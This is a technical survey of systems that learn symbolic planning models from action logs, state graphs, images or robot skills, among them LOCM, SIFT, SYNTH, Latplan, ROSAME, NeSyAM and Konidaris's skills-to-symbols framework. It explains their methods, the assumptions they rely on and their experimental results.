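| Freecell, computer game | Human players | Not reported | Not reported | Correct once people had declared three static relations |

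For the last test, they modified an open-source Freecell program to record people's moves. LOCM learned everything that changes during the game, including the state of the hand. It did not learn which cards may go on which, because these relations are static (no action changes them). The researchers added three lines that named the missing relations and identified the actions and arguments they restrict. LOCM then read the individual facts from the log. It found all 48 cases of one card following another in its suit, but only 88 of the 96 pairs that the rules allow in a column. The other eight pairs are an ace on a two, which no player had tried because the move is legal but never useful.

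Random logs, by contrast, have the advantage of containing pointless moves, which show what is possible. They must also contain more than one object of each sort. If a log contains only one wrench, every action that mentions a wrench mentions the same one, and LOCM attaches it to states where it is irrelevant.

Later systems tried to learn the static relations too. *ASCoL* (Jilani, Crampton and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that analyses the same logs after LOCM has finished. Only part of it had been built, and that part could learn only that two arguments must differ, such as the two places a ferry sails between. *Domain Model Acquisition in the Presence of Static Relations* (Gregory and Cresswell) presents LOP, a system that addresses the wider problem.

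LOCM probably fails in Driverlog because it assumes that an action always starts from the same state. People can load a truck whether or not it has a driver, so LOCM has to merge the two states. It would make the same mistake in Delivery. The robot can move with or without a parcel, so LOCM would merge all the states of the imaginary object into one. It would find equivalents of robot-at, at and holding but not of hand-empty, and a planner using its model could make the robot pick up one package after another. Cresswell and Gregory (2011), in *Generalised Domain Model Acquisition from Action Traces*, relaxed the restriction in LOCM2, which can describe one object with several state machines. LOCM2 works in more domains, but neither system came with a clear account of when it would succeed.

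### The simplest model of a whole state graph

Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning*, used a different kind of evidence, the complete state graph of one small problem. This graph has a node for every reachable state and an arrow for every possible action. The nodes are unlabeled, and each arrow is labeled only with an action name such as "pick", without any objects. The program has to find objects, predicates and action schemas that would generate a graph of exactly the same shape. Many models could do this, so it looks for simple ones, with few predicates and few arguments.

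An outer loop fixes the size of the model, including the exact number of predicates and objects. A SAT solver then looks for a model of that size. Unlike the solver in ARMS, it must satisfy every constraint. For the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with three disks and three pegs, which has 27 states, the limits that Bonet and Geffner set allowed 6,390 model sizes. They tried a random tenth of these for up to an hour each. One size produced a model after 28 minutes, and that model also worked for a puzzle with four disks and another with four pegs. Other searches found general models for stacking blocks and for Gripper, in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms.

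Bonet and Geffner first tried to learn propositional models, but this failed because the most compact propositional description of a graph numbers its states in binary. Seven true-or-false facts are enough to distinguish 88 states, but none of them has to mean anything. Meaningful predicates appeared only when the program had to use the same predicates and schemas for many objects. Besides carrying over to new objects, lifted models have predicates that are more likely to correspond to something real, because each predicate must be reused.

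The predicates can still be strange. In one learned model of the blocks domain, a single predicate has two meanings. If its two arguments differ, it means that one block is not on another, and if they are the same, it means that the block is not on the table. People use two predicates for this, but the program was searching for a small model, and using one predicate made the model smaller.

The method could handle only small graphs because the constraints need a separate variable for every possible fact in every state. For Gripper with three balls, a graph of 88 states, the solver had to handle about 1.6 million variables and 6.2 million constraints. In *Learning First-Order Representations for Planning from Black-Box States*, Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021) replaced the thousands of SAT searches with at most ten runs of a solver for a richer logical language. This was faster, and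 in some domains it proved that no simpler model existed. With three blocks and a robot arm, it found a provably simplest model, but the graph of 22 states was too small to learn from, and the model failed on larger problems. With four blocks, a graph of 125 states, it found nothing in two hours. A fifth block would have raised the number of states to 866.

An agent also rarely has a graph of every transition. Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the experiment with graphs from random walks that covered only some of the transitions, together with the number of actions of each kind available in every visited state. In most domains, 60% of the transitions gave good results. For the Towers of Hanoi, all ten such samples led to models that worked on larger puzzles.

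### SIFT: testing one predicate at a time

In *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone*, Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2025) went back to logs that name the objects. Their system, SIFT, lists the predicates that could exist and tests each one separately, rather than searching for a whole model at once.

A domain model normally lists, for each action, the facts that it changes. SIFT reverses this and lists, for each predicate, the actions that change it. In Delivery, robot-at(c) changes when c is the first or the second argument of move. Gösgens and colleagues write these two cases as move[1] and move[2] and call them action patterns. Similarly, pick[1,2] refers to the package and the cell of a pick action, in that order, and pick[ ] refers to neither. A candidate predicate, which they call a feature, is a pair

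f = ⟨k, B⟩,

where k is the number of arguments and B is a set of action patterns with k positions each. It represents the hypothesis that the hidden model contains a predicate with k arguments that changes under the patterns in B and no others. For example, at(p, c) corresponds to ⟨2, {pick[1,2], drop[1,2]}⟩.

The test depends on an assumption that the hidden domain is well-formed, which means that no action adds a fact that is already true or deletes one that is already false. Each pattern has a sign, plus if it makes the fact true and minus if it makes it false. SIFT takes one particular fact and lists the actions in the trace that would change it. If patterns a[t] and b[t′] come one after the other in this list, then

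sign(a[t]) ≠ sign(b[t′]),

because a fact that has just become true can only become false next, and the reverse.

In the trace pick(o1, c), move(c, c′), drop(o1, c′), pick(o1, c′), one candidate is a predicate of packages that changes only under pick[1] and drop[1]. The relevant actions for o1 are pick, drop and pick, so pick[1] and drop[1] must have opposite signs. This is possible, so the candidate survives. If pick has the plus sign, the predicate means "holding"; if drop has it, the predicate means "not holding", which a planner can use equally well.

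Now suppose that a predicate changes under pick[1] alone. The relevant actions are the two picks, with nothing between them, so the rule requires sign(pick[1]) ≠ sign(pick[1]). No sign can differ from itself, so the trace refutes the candidate. Applying the same test to other candidates gives:

| Patterns | Relevant actions in the trace | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick[1], drop[1] | o1: pick, drop, pick | Survives | holding |
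| pick[1] | o1: pick, pick | Refuted | – |
| pick[ ], drop[ ] | pick, drop, pick | Survives | hand-empty, with drop as plus |
| pick[1,2], drop[1,2] | o1 and c: pick; o1 and c′: drop, pick | Survives | at, with drop as plus |
| move[1], move[2] | c: move; c′: move | Survives | robot-at |
| drop[1] | o1: drop | Survives so far | None |
| move[2] | c′: move | Survives so far | The robot has arrived here and never leaves |

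The last two candidates remain only because the trace is short. If the robot drops o1 again, the log contains two drops with no relevant action between them, which refutes drop[1]. The candidate move[2] corresponds to the faulty move in Delivery, and the robot's second arrival in c′ refutes it. A long enough log can therefore reveal that fault without recording states, provided the domain is well-formed. If the domain were not assumed to be well-formed, move could add the same fact twice and the faulty model would remain possible.

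To check a candidate, SIFT gives one pattern a plus, then gives the opposite sign to every pattern that must differ, and continues until it has assigned all the signs or reaches a contradiction. This takes time proportional to the number of patterns, and collecting the constraints takes time proportional to the length of the trace. There could still be too many candidates to check, since even Gripper's three actions allow 16,383 with two arguments. SIFT therefore sorts the objects by kind, much as LOCM does, and considers only combinations of matching kinds, which leaves 12.

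The surviving candidates become the predicates of the model, and their signs give the effects. For preconditions, SIFT keeps whatever held before every observed use of an action, as learners with given predicates do. It also records the combinations of objects that occurred with each action, rather than looking for a compact static predicate such as adjacent, so someone would have to list the possible moves for a new building.

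### Proofs and experiments

Gösgens and colleagues prove that no trace from a well-formed domain can refute a predicate of the hidden model, because the predicate's real signs always satisfy the constraints. They also prove that some finite set of traces refutes every wrong candidate and leaves a model that permits the same action sequences as the hidden one. These traces may have to be extended to record that two action sequences led to the same state. The proof does not show how to recognise when the traces are sufficient, and Gösgens and colleagues suspect that no general method exists. Like SAM's guarantee, the proof assumes a log without errors. For logs with errors, they suggest waiting for several contradictions before discarding a candidate, but they did not test this.

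In the main experiment, SIFT learned from five random traces in each of 14 domains. The researchers then checked whether the learned models permitted and forbade the right actions in larger problems. Twelve of the 14 domains passed every test. A selection of the results, averaged over 25 runs, shows how the domains differed:

| Domain | Actions per trace | Changing predicates in the original | Predicates learned | Seconds | Tests passed |
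|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | 25 | 2 | 4 | 24 | 100% |
| Blocks, four actions | 85 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 100% |
| Delivery, several robots | 350 | 3 | 5 | 100 | 100% |
| Sliding tiles | 200 | 2 | 26 | 311 | 100% |
| Logistics | 350 | 2 | 7 | 1,304 | 100% |
| Grid | 10,000 | 6 | 29.7 | 36 | 0% |
| Sokoban | 10,000 | 2 | 126.2 | 220 | 4% |

The perfect scores partly reflect the design, because the researchers chose trace lengths close to the shortest that gave 100%. The lengths are more informative than the scores, and most are modest. With fewer traces, the success rate was often below 100%. In Delivery, it was 36% with one trace and 84% with three.

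The extra predicates are correct but redundant. In the blocks domain, for example, SIFT learned a predicate that is true when one of two blocks is directly on the other, without showing which is on top. For sliding tiles, 24 of the 26 predicates are redundant. This redundancy would make the model harder for a person to read.

SIFT failed on Grid, a world of keys and locked cells, and Sokoban, a box-pushing game, because random actions soon lead to dead ends, such as a box stuck in a corner. It learned both domains when the researchers added an action for relocking cells in Grid and one for pulling boxes in Sokoban. Longer traces wouldn't be enough for the original Grid, because the robot opens each lock only once, from one neighbouring cell, so no single trace can show that opening it from another side leads to the same state. With extended traces, SIFT learned the original versions of both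 domains too.

SIFT can also use complete state graphs. It learned the eight-tile sliding puzzle from a graph of 181,440 states in a little over three hours. This graph has about 2,000 times as many states as the largest one from which the earlier solvers had learned a model. But SIFT received the objects as well as the action names, while those solvers received only the names. The main objection to SIFT is based on this difference.

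### What the arguments give away

Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), who designed SIFT, object in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* that STRIPS actions often presuppose knowledge of the model that the system is supposed to learn. In STRIPS, an action can change a fact only if every object in that fact is one of the action's arguments. Unstacking a block makes the block underneath clear, so the action unstack needs both blocks as arguments, even though a person giving the order would name only the block to lift.

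In Delivery, the action pick(parcel, a1) includes the cell because the fact at(parcel, a1) changes. Whoever programs the robot to record the cell has already decided that the parcel's relation to it matters. The Freecell logs provided the same kind of help, since they listed both cards when a player moved one onto another.

*Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) had already offered a partial answer with a system called SYNTH. It learns from logs that leave out any argument the state determines. In the sliding-tile puzzle, the log may contain just the word "up". SYNTH finds the blank cell, then the cell above it, then the tile in that cell. It adds conditions one at a time until exactly one object satisfies them in every state where the action occurred. The logs contained half the usual arguments on average, and SYNTH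 learned correct models in all 14 domains, in 28 minutes or less.

However, SYNTH must observe the states, and people must supply the predicates that describe them. They can leave out a few that can be defined from the other predicates, such as "blank", which is true of a cell with no tile. If the examples are too small, SYNTH can also learn descriptions that pick out the right object only by accident. In one version of the tile puzzle, it needed a five-by-five board to avoid this.

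The 2026 paper combines the two methods in a system called SIFT+, which observes no states and whose logs may omit some arguments. Suppose the log for a move gives only the destination. SIFT+ tests whether some predicate is true of only one cell at a time, with each move making it true of the destination and false of the previous cell. This predicate is robot-at. After learning it, SIFT+ can fill in the missing cells and use them to learn further predicates, including one for the package that the robot holds. The log for drop then needs no arguments, because the package can only be the one the robot is holding. In the blocks domain, SIFT+ recovers the lower block when the log for unstack gives only the upper one.

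SYNTH+ also starts with some observed predicates and can manage with still fewer arguments. For Delivery with one robot, the requirements are:

| Actions in the log | What else the system must observe | System |
|---|---|---|
| move(c, c′), pick(o, c), drop(o, c) | Nothing | SIFT |
| move(c′), pick(o), drop() | Nothing | SIFT+ |
| right(), up() and so on, pick(o), drop() | The robot's cell, and which cells are next to each other in each direction | SYNTH+ |
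| right(), up() and so on, pick(), drop() | The same, plus any package in the robot's own cell, with at most one package per cell | SYNTH+ |

If the log leaves out the actions' arguments, the system therefore needs observations of the state to compensate. The last row is close to what a robot with a short-range sensor might record, but somebody has to supply the predicates for what the robot observes.

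SIFT+ learned correct models in all 14 test domains from logs that contained, on average, 55% of the STRIPS arguments. Thirteen domains took under three minutes each, while Driverlog took 31 hours, with about 1.5 million candidates of the new type to test. Gösgens and colleagues removed only arguments that their algorithms could infer, so the experiment does not show how SIFT+ would perform on logs missing other arguments.

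The guarantee for SIFT+ also needs more assumptions than the one for SIFT. The agent must be able to return to the initial state from every reachable state, and the missing arguments and predicates must not depend on each other circularly. In the experiments, the learner received extended traces, which mark certain states as the same but don't describe any state. A robot could obtain some of this information by starting repeatedly from the same arrangement, which is easier in a laboratory than in a working warehouse.

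### Predicates without names or sensors

In all these systems, people still divide the activity into named actions. Except in the work on state graphs, they also identify the objects consistently, so that a parcel dropped in one cell and later picked up there is called o1 both times. LOCM and SIFT learn predicates, preconditions and effects, but the predicates have no meaningful names. The published tables for SIFT describe one predicate as "ball is grabbed" because the researchers worked out its meaning from the actions that change it.

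This matters for planning because a problem instance has to state the initial situation and the goal in the learned predicates. For Freecell, Cresswell and colleagues avoided the problem by describing the opening layout as a series of actions that deal the cards into columns, and the goal as a series that places them in the home cells. LOCM's model converts both into facts, so nobody has to know what card_state3 means. The method works for any situation that a user can describe as the result of known actions.

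A robot that enters an unfamiliar building has no such description. Its camera may show a parcel on the floor, but a model learned from logs doesn't connect that image with the predicate for a parcel's location. The robot can infer some facts by acting, since a successful pick shows that the parcel was in that cell and the hand was empty. To know these facts before it acts, it needs detectors for the learned predicates, which a person or another learning program has to provide. Bonet and Geffner left this symbol grounding problem for future work and noted that systems that learn from images address it directly, though the symbols those systems learn are usually less clear-cut.

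Jansen and colleagues ask whether their approach could extend to Atari-style video games, where actions have no arguments and the program's only input is coloured cells. Objects in these games may cover many cells and are not directly observable. They expect such an extension to need a richer language than SYNTH's, with definitions that connect objects to the colours on the screen.

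## Latplan: learning a planning model from images

LOCM and SIFT learn from logs in which someone has already named the actions and told the objects apart. Latplan, which Asai and Fukunaga introduced in 2017 and developed with Hiroshi Kajino and Christian Muise until 2022, learns only from pairs of images. Each pair shows a scene before and after one permitted move, such as sliding a tile in a puzzle. The images have no labels for actions or objects, so the system has to work out which facts describe a scene and which kinds of move exist.

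Latplan turns a few thousand such pairs into a PDDL domain model. A person then supplies one image of the current situation and one of the goal. Latplan translates both into a problem instance, passes it to an ordinary planner, and converts the plan back into a series of images.

### From an image to a string of bits

A planner works with true-or-false facts, so Latplan first turns each image into bits using an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the difference between the original and rebuilt images.

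The code in an ordinary autoencoder consists of arbitrary numbers. Latplan gradually pushes these numbers towards 0 or 1 during training, until the code is a string of bits such as 1001. Each bit serves as a proposition, named z0, z1 and so on. Rounding the numbers after training wouldn't work, because the decoder wouldn't have learned to rebuild images from zeros and ones. This design also handles symbol grounding, since the encoder computes every fact from the image.

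A code for N different scenes needs at least log₂ N bits. The 8-puzzle has 362,880 arrangements, so 19 bits would be enough. Finding the shortest code is hard and unnecessary here, so Asai and Fukunaga allowed 50, 100 or 300 bits. The training does not favour bits that a person could name. A bit might be true when the 6 is in the top left corner, but it might equally respond to a pattern spread over several tiles.

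### From pairs of codes to actions

The simplest way to get actions is to turn every pair into an action of its own. If the code changes from 1001 to 1100, the action is:

```
(:action a1
  :precondition (and (z0) (not (z1)) (not (z2)) (z3))
  :effect (and (z1) (not (z3))))
```

Each action's preconditions are the whole code of the first image, and its effects are the bits that changed. The model therefore contains only the moves in the training images. A complete model of the 8-puzzle would require images of all 967,680 moves, which is impractical to collect.

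In 2018, Asai and Fukunaga added a second network that sorts the moves into kinds. One half takes the codes from before and after a move and picks a single label from a fixed list, and this label becomes the name of the action. The other half takes only the label and the code from before the move, and predicts the code after it. Since a label carries so little information, the network can predict well only if it gives the same label to moves that change the code in similar ways.

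This network could predict moves missing from the training images, but it didn't produce PDDL. The effect of a label could depend on the current state in arbitrarily complicated ways. When Asai translated one of these networks into PDDL, the file was too large for modern planners to process.

### Building STRIPS into the network

A STRIPS action adds and deletes the same facts wherever an agent uses it. The next version of Latplan builds this rule into the network, which predicts the code after a move as

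z′ = step(m(z) + e(a)).

Here z is the code before the move, and m turns each bit into an ordinary number, with a higher number for 1 than for 0. The vector e(a) contains one number per bit and depends only on the action a. The step function turns positive sums into 1 and negative sums into 0. Suppose m turns 0 into −1 and 1 into +1, and an action has the effect numbers 3, −3 and 0.2:

| | First bit | Second bit | Third bit |
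|---|---|---|---|
| Effect number | 3 | −3 | 0.2 |
| If the bit was 0 | −1 + 3 = 2, so 1 | −1 − 3 = −4, so 0 | −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, so 0 |
| If the bit was 1 | 1 + 3 = 4, so 1 | 1 − 3 = −2, so 0 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so 1 |
| Meaning | Added | Deleted | Unchanged |

m(1) is always higher than m(0), so the same effect number cannot turn 0 into 1 and also turn 1 into 0. Each action therefore adds a given bit, deletes it or leaves it unchanged. A program finds an action's effects by entering a code of all zeros and recording which bits become 1, then entering a code of all ones and recording which become 0.

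Latplan trains the codes and the actions together. The choice of codes determines how many actions a model needs, which Asai and Fukunaga illustrate with a cube whose corners are states and whose edges are moves. If the corners have their natural coordinates, from 000 to 111, six actions cover every move in both directions. If the same eight codes are shuffled among the corners, the model needs 18 actions. Joint training favours codes in which many moves share the same effects.

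The STRIPS rule may also make learning more reliable. When Reiter and colleagues tested this in their DIAS network, 110 of 140 runs recovered the domain exactly with STRIPS effects, compared with 82 when the effects could depend on the current state.

At first, Latplan took an action's preconditions to be the bits that had the same value before every observed use of the action. This misses patterns such as "either z2 and z3 are true and z4 is false, or the reverse", because none of the three bits is constant. The final version learns preconditions as effects that run backwards in time. A mirror image of the network receives the action and the code after the move, and predicts the code before it. If undoing an action always makes a bit true, that bit is a precondition. The backward network follows the same rule as the forward one and is trained together with the codes, so training adjusts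 the codes until a plain list of preconditions is enough.

### One scene, two codes

The autoencoder usually has more bits than it needs. If a bit makes no difference to the rebuilt image, training does not settle its value, so it may come out as 0 or 1 at random, or change with a little camera noise. The decoder learns to ignore the bit, but a planner treats codes that differ only in that bit as different states. Asai and Fukunaga call this the symbol stability problem.

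Suppose that one move leads from scene A to scene B, another leads from B to C, and the third bit of the code is surplus. The training pairs might produce these codes:

| Move | Code before | Code after |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1001 | 1100 |
| B to C | 1110 | 0110 |

Scene B has the code 1100 in the first pair and 1110 in the second. If each pair becomes one action, a planner that starts in A can reach 1100 but can't go on, because the second action requires 1110. It reports that there is no plan, although two moves would reach C.

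Unstable bits can also slow the search. A scene with ten of them has up to 1,024 codes, so the planner may explore the same scene many times. Unstable bits can make plans too long as well, because the goal is a complete string of bits and the planner may add moves just to reach the code that the encoder gave the goal image.

Asai and Fukunaga's remedy has two parts. After training, they switch off the random sampling that the autoencoder needs while it learns. They also change a penalty in the training. If q is the probability that a bit is true, the penalty for that bit is

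q · log(q/ε) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − ε)),

which is lowest when q = ε. The standard choice is ε = 0.5, so a useless bit drifts towards an even chance of being true, where the slightest noise can change it. Asai and Fukunaga use ε = 0.1. With natural logarithms, a bit that is certainly true then costs 2.30 and one that is certainly false costs 0.11, so a bit stays false unless the decoder needs it to be true. PDDL also treats facts as false by default.

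The new penalty made the codes more stable, and planners less often searched the whole state space without finding a plan. In the final version of Latplan, it modestly increased the number of problems solved with the best search method, from 248 to 256 out of 280. In Sokoban, it also raised the share of working plans that were as short as possible from about 79% to 97%. The comparison may understate the benefit, because Asai and Fukunaga picked the best of 30 settings for each penalty, and the settings included the number of bits. Someone who couldn't try so many settings would probably gain more from the new penalty.

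### Results in six domains

Asai and Fukunaga tested Latplan on image versions of six domains without changing the code or the design of the network. The model sizes below are for the settings with the best training score:

| Domain | Images | Moves sampled | Bits in use | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle | Handwritten digits | 5,000 | 225 | 1,665 |
| 15-puzzle | A scrambled photograph of a mandrill | 20,000 | 299 | 3,469 |
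| LightsOut | 25 lights; pressing one also switches its neighbours | 5,000 | 35 | 941 |
| Twisted LightsOut | The same lights, distorted into a swirl | 5,000 | 63 | 1,069 |
| Blocksworld | Four blocks in a 3D scene | 20,000 | 100 | 2,366 |
| Sokoban | A small box-pushing level | 20,000 | 103 | 47,495 |

A person could write these models more compactly. A propositional model of LightsOut needs 25 facts and 512 STRIPS actions, one for each button and each on/off combination of the lights it switches. For the 8-puzzle, 81 facts and 192 actions are enough. Sokoban's total comes from a flaw in the network. In rare cases, training makes m assign a lower number to 1 than to 0, and an action then flips a bit. STRIPS cannot express a flip, so the program splits the action in two for every such bit, and five bits produce 32 copies. With these settings, the splitting turned about 1,100 actions into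 more than 47,000.

The samples also differed in how many of the possible moves they covered. The 5,000 LightsOut moves were about six in every million possible moves. The Sokoban sample contained at least a fifth of all moves, so success there is weaker evidence that the system can generalise.

For planning, each set had 40 problems, half of them set up with seven moves and half with 14. The planner had ten minutes for each. A separate program checked whether the images in the resulting plan showed only legal moves. The table gives the number of valid plans for four search methods:

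| Problems | Blind search | Merge-and-shrink | LM-cut | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, usual goal | 39 | 39 | 39 | 35 |
| 8-puzzle, random goals | 34 | 33 | 32 | 32 |
| 15-puzzle | 23 | 32 | 30 | 15 |
| LightsOut | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Twisted LightsOut | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 32 | 33 | 34 | 19 |
| Sokoban | 39 | 39 | 38 | 31 |
| All 280 | 247 | 256 | 213 | 212 |

Learning the preconditions backwards accounts for much of this success. With the earlier method, merge-and-shrink found one valid plan in Blocksworld and 14 in Sokoban. In the 15-puzzle, however, it found 40 valid plans with the earlier method and 32 with backward learning.

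Blind search uses no estimate of the distance to the goal, while the other three methods use heuristics, estimates that a planner computes from the model alone. Researchers developed these heuristics on hand-written models, and Asai and Fukunaga saw little reason to expect them to work on bits from a neural network. All three reduced the number of states the planner had to examine. Merge-and-shrink also cut search time by a factor of about ten. LM-cut takes so long to evaluate each state that it was often slower than blind search, and it solved only half of the LightsOut problems. LAMA saved time only on the harder problems.

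This is good evidence for one of the claimed advantages of symbols, that a planner can use general knowledge about search in a domain it has never met. The evidence for guarantees is weaker. Merge-and-shrink guarantees the shortest plan in the model, but only six of its 39 valid plans for the 8-puzzle with the usual goal were the shortest in reality. (Other settings did much better on this measure.)

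The success rates also make Latplan look somewhat better than it is. For each domain, Asai and Fukunaga report the setting that produced the most valid plans. They needed a hand-written checking program for each domain to identify this setting, and an agent on its own would not have one.

### Limits that remained

Latplan's training pairs have to cover a domain evenly, so people wrote a generator program for each domain to produce them. The Sokoban generator first listed every reachable state, which it could do only because it contained the rules of the game. Asai and Fukunaga give the example of a spacecraft exploring alone, which could record only the moves it happened to make.

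Latplan's clearest failure was on a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with four disks and four pegs, which it rarely solved even though the puzzle has just 256 states, far fewer than the 15-puzzle. One likely reason is that the smallest disk seldom appears near the top of the image, so the autoencoder has few examples of that case. Latplan would also fail if someone rotated the digits of the 8-puzzle or wrote them in different handwriting.

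Latplan still needs predictable moves and images that show the whole state, and Asai and Fukunaga list several other restrictions. The goal has to be one complete scene, so a user can't ask for three tiles in their places and leave the rest open. The model is propositional, so adding a fifth block to Blocksworld means training again from scratch. Training took 5 to 15 hours in the larger domains. A Latplan action is also only a change of bits. A series of images is enough to solve a puzzle, but a robot would still need a way to carry out each change.

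People also can't interpret the symbols. Asai and Fukunaga accept this, which is why Latplan shows its plans as images. A person can use the images to check a particular plan, but to check the model itself they would have to work out what hundreds of bits stand for. In *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces*, Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2026) object that Latplan's model is uninterpretable, tied to a fixed set of objects and useless for planning without images.

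### Readable models with given predicates

In 2024, the same three researchers had presented ROSAME, which learns lifted schemas with readable names but no longer invents its symbols. People supply the predicates, the action names and parameter types, and the objects. Each training trace consists of a series of images, the action taken between each image and the next, and a description of the final state in the given predicates.

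ROSAME works with an image recogniser, a network that estimates how likely each fact is to be true in each image. For every way a predicate can apply to an action's parameters, ROSAME assigns probabilities to the four STRIPS options (ignore, require, require and delete, or add). Training adjusts both parts together so that the facts in one image and the effects of the action predict the facts in the next. The described final state ties the recogniser's outputs to their names. Without it, the output called "holding" could come to represent something else.

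Later systems changed these inputs. The 2026 system from Xi and colleagues works without the record of actions. DIAS receives the action names without their objects, but needs symbolic states instead of images. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) presents NeSyAM, which accepts images that show only part of the scene.

| System | Predicates given? | Actions observed? | States described in symbols | Images |
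|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latplan | No | No | None | Before and after each move |
| ROSAME | Yes | Yes, with their objects | The last | All earlier states |
| Xi and colleagues' 2026 system | Yes | No, only the list of possible actions | The first and last | All states in between |
| DIAS | Yes | Names only | All | None |
| NeSyAM | Yes | Yes, with their objects | The last | Earlier states, partly hidden |

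Without a record of actions, the 2026 system has to infer each action from the states before and after it. Errors in its predictions of states, actions and schemas can then reinforce one another. To correct them, Xi and colleagues take three or four traces in each round of training and pass the network's predictions to an optimisation program, which searches for the states, actions and schemas that obey the rules of planning exactly and stay as close as possible to those predictions. The network then trains on this corrected version, which is given less weight as it gets older.

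The system recovered the schemas without error in all five test domains, one of which had two styles of image. Without the optimisation program, it made errors in Gripper and in both versions of Blocksworld. In Gripper, the program raised the share of actions identified correctly from 8% to 100%.

A model can count as "correct" here even if its action names are swapped. In the published Blocksworld model, the action called pickup requires the arm to be holding a block and puts that block on the table, which is the right schema for putdown. Nobody had told the system which name went with which move, so a person would have to relabel the actions before using them to give instructions.

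The experiments also supplied more symbolic knowledge than the word "unsupervised" suggests. Each Blocksworld trace had three steps and four states, and the system received descriptions of two of those states. Traces of up to nine steps worked in Gripper and Logistics, but the optimisation problem grows quickly with trace length.

DIAS gives some idea of how accurately a recogniser would have to read the images. Reiter and colleagues recovered nine of 14 domains exactly in all ten runs, using only clean symbolic states and action names. They then flipped facts at random to imitate perception errors. With an average of one wrong fact per transition, seven of the domains, including one version of Blocksworld, were never recovered exactly.

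By comparison, the recogniser in Xi and colleagues' Blocksworld test with handwritten digits got about 97.8% of the 36 facts in each state right, which means about 0.8 errors per state, or 1.6 per transition. Their system still found the right schemas, perhaps because it learned the recogniser and the schemas together and the optimisation program corrected both.

Hidden parts of a scene cause a different kind of error. Suppose the delivery robot picks up a parcel while something blocks the camera's view of the gripper. ROSAME compares each image with the next, so a poor estimate of the state in one image leads to errors in what it learns about the action. NeSyAM estimates the first state, simulates whole sequences of states using its current schemas, and checks how well each sequence fits all the images and the described final state. If the robot later drops the parcel in a2 and the final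 description places it there, the robot must have been holding it in between.

Kikaj and colleagues compared the two systems on six sets of images. The correct schemas contained 90 preconditions and effects, counting a fact that an action requires and deletes once. In another 101 cases, the fact had nothing to do with the action. The table shows how many cases each system got right, averaged over three runs:

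| Images | System | Real preconditions and effects (of 90) | Irrelevant facts (of 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | ROSAME | 87 | 96 |
| Fully visible | NeSyAM | 90 | 28 |
| Random parts hidden | ROSAME | 61 | 46 |
| Random parts hidden | NeSyAM | 88 | 36 |
| Parts relevant to the action hidden | ROSAME | 68 | 59 |
| Parts relevant to the action hidden | NeSyAM | 89 | 24 |

NeSyAM finds nearly everything that belongs in a schema but also includes much that doesn't. Many of the extra entries are false preconditions, like the charger in the pick examples, which successful actions alone can't rule out. Kikaj and colleagues counted correct entries but didn't test the models with a planner, so how much these errors affect planning is unknown.

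Supplying the predicates removes several of Latplan's limits. A user can state a partial goal such as at(parcel, a2), read the schemas, and apply them to new objects without relearning them. The recogniser may still need more training to handle new objects, since Xi and colleagues used the same objects in every trace of a domain. They still needed varied data, and wrote their own generators for three of the five domains to get a wide enough range of starting states.

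The drawback is that people again decide which facts matter. Asai and Fukunaga cite the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, who describe systems that only connect human symbols to data as "parasitic", because the symbols already divide the world into categories. ROSAME and its successors fit that description, which is also why people can read their models. None of them could add the predicate liftable for the robot with the weak gripper. Xi and colleagues hope to remove the need for people to supply predicates, and other researchers have begun using pretrained vision models to propose them.

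## Deriving symbols from a robot's skills

Systems that learn from images either take their predicates from people or produce bits that people can't interpret. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) instead give a robot skills, such as opening a cupboard or picking up a bottle, and derive the symbols by computing which facts a planner needs to put those skills in sequence. Unlike Latplan's actions, each action in the resulting model comes with a program that carries it out.

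### Start sets, end sets and symbols

A skill, called an "option" in reinforcement learning, consists of a control program, a set of states in which the robot can start it, and a rule for when it stops. The skill's end set is the set of states the robot may be in afterwards. Konidaris and colleagues assume that the robot can tell whether a skill can start in its current state, but not that it has a list of all the states in which the skill can start.

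A state here is a list of sensor readings. A symbol is a name for a set of states, together with a test for whether a state belongs to it. For instance, the symbol at-table-13 names all the combinations of readings in which the robot is close enough to a particular table. Because the test is part of the symbol's definition, every symbol is grounded in sensor readings.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock in a small grid, a much larger grid, or a real room where it uses a camera and jointed arms. The skills are far harder to acquire in the room than in the small grid. But once the robot can approach the key, pick it up, approach the lock and open it, four true-or-false facts are enough for planning in all three cases, because the skills handle everything else. These facts are whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key and whether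 the lock is open.

### Which symbols a planner needs

Take a plan in which the robot runs skill A and then skill B, beginning somewhere in a set of states Z. Write image(Z, A) for the states that A can lead to from Z. The robot is certain to be able to carry out the plan if and only if

Z ⊆ start(A) and image(Z, A) ⊆ start(B).

Each skill added to the plan adds one such condition. The goal can be treated as an imaginary last skill that can start only in goal states.

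Konidaris and colleagues prove that a planner can determine whether any sequence of skills is certain to be executable if its symbols can express every start set and it can compute every image. Both abilities are also necessary, because the planner's test accepts exactly the plans that are certain to be executable, and any other correct test must be equivalent to it. The proof of necessity assumes that the planner must evaluate every possible plan from every possible set of starting states, so a robot with one fixed task could manage with fewer distinctions.

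The theorem does not guarantee a short list of symbols. A planner would need infinitely many symbols to describe a skill that took each of infinitely many starting states to a different end state. The method therefore needs skills with regular outcomes. In the simplest case, a skill ends in the same set of states wherever it starts, as when a robot drives to a charging point. The planner can then use a graph with one node per skill and an arrow from skill A to skill B if B can start from every state in which A can end. The skill "walk through the door you are facing" does not meet this condition because its result depends on the door, but splitting it into one skill per door solves the problem.

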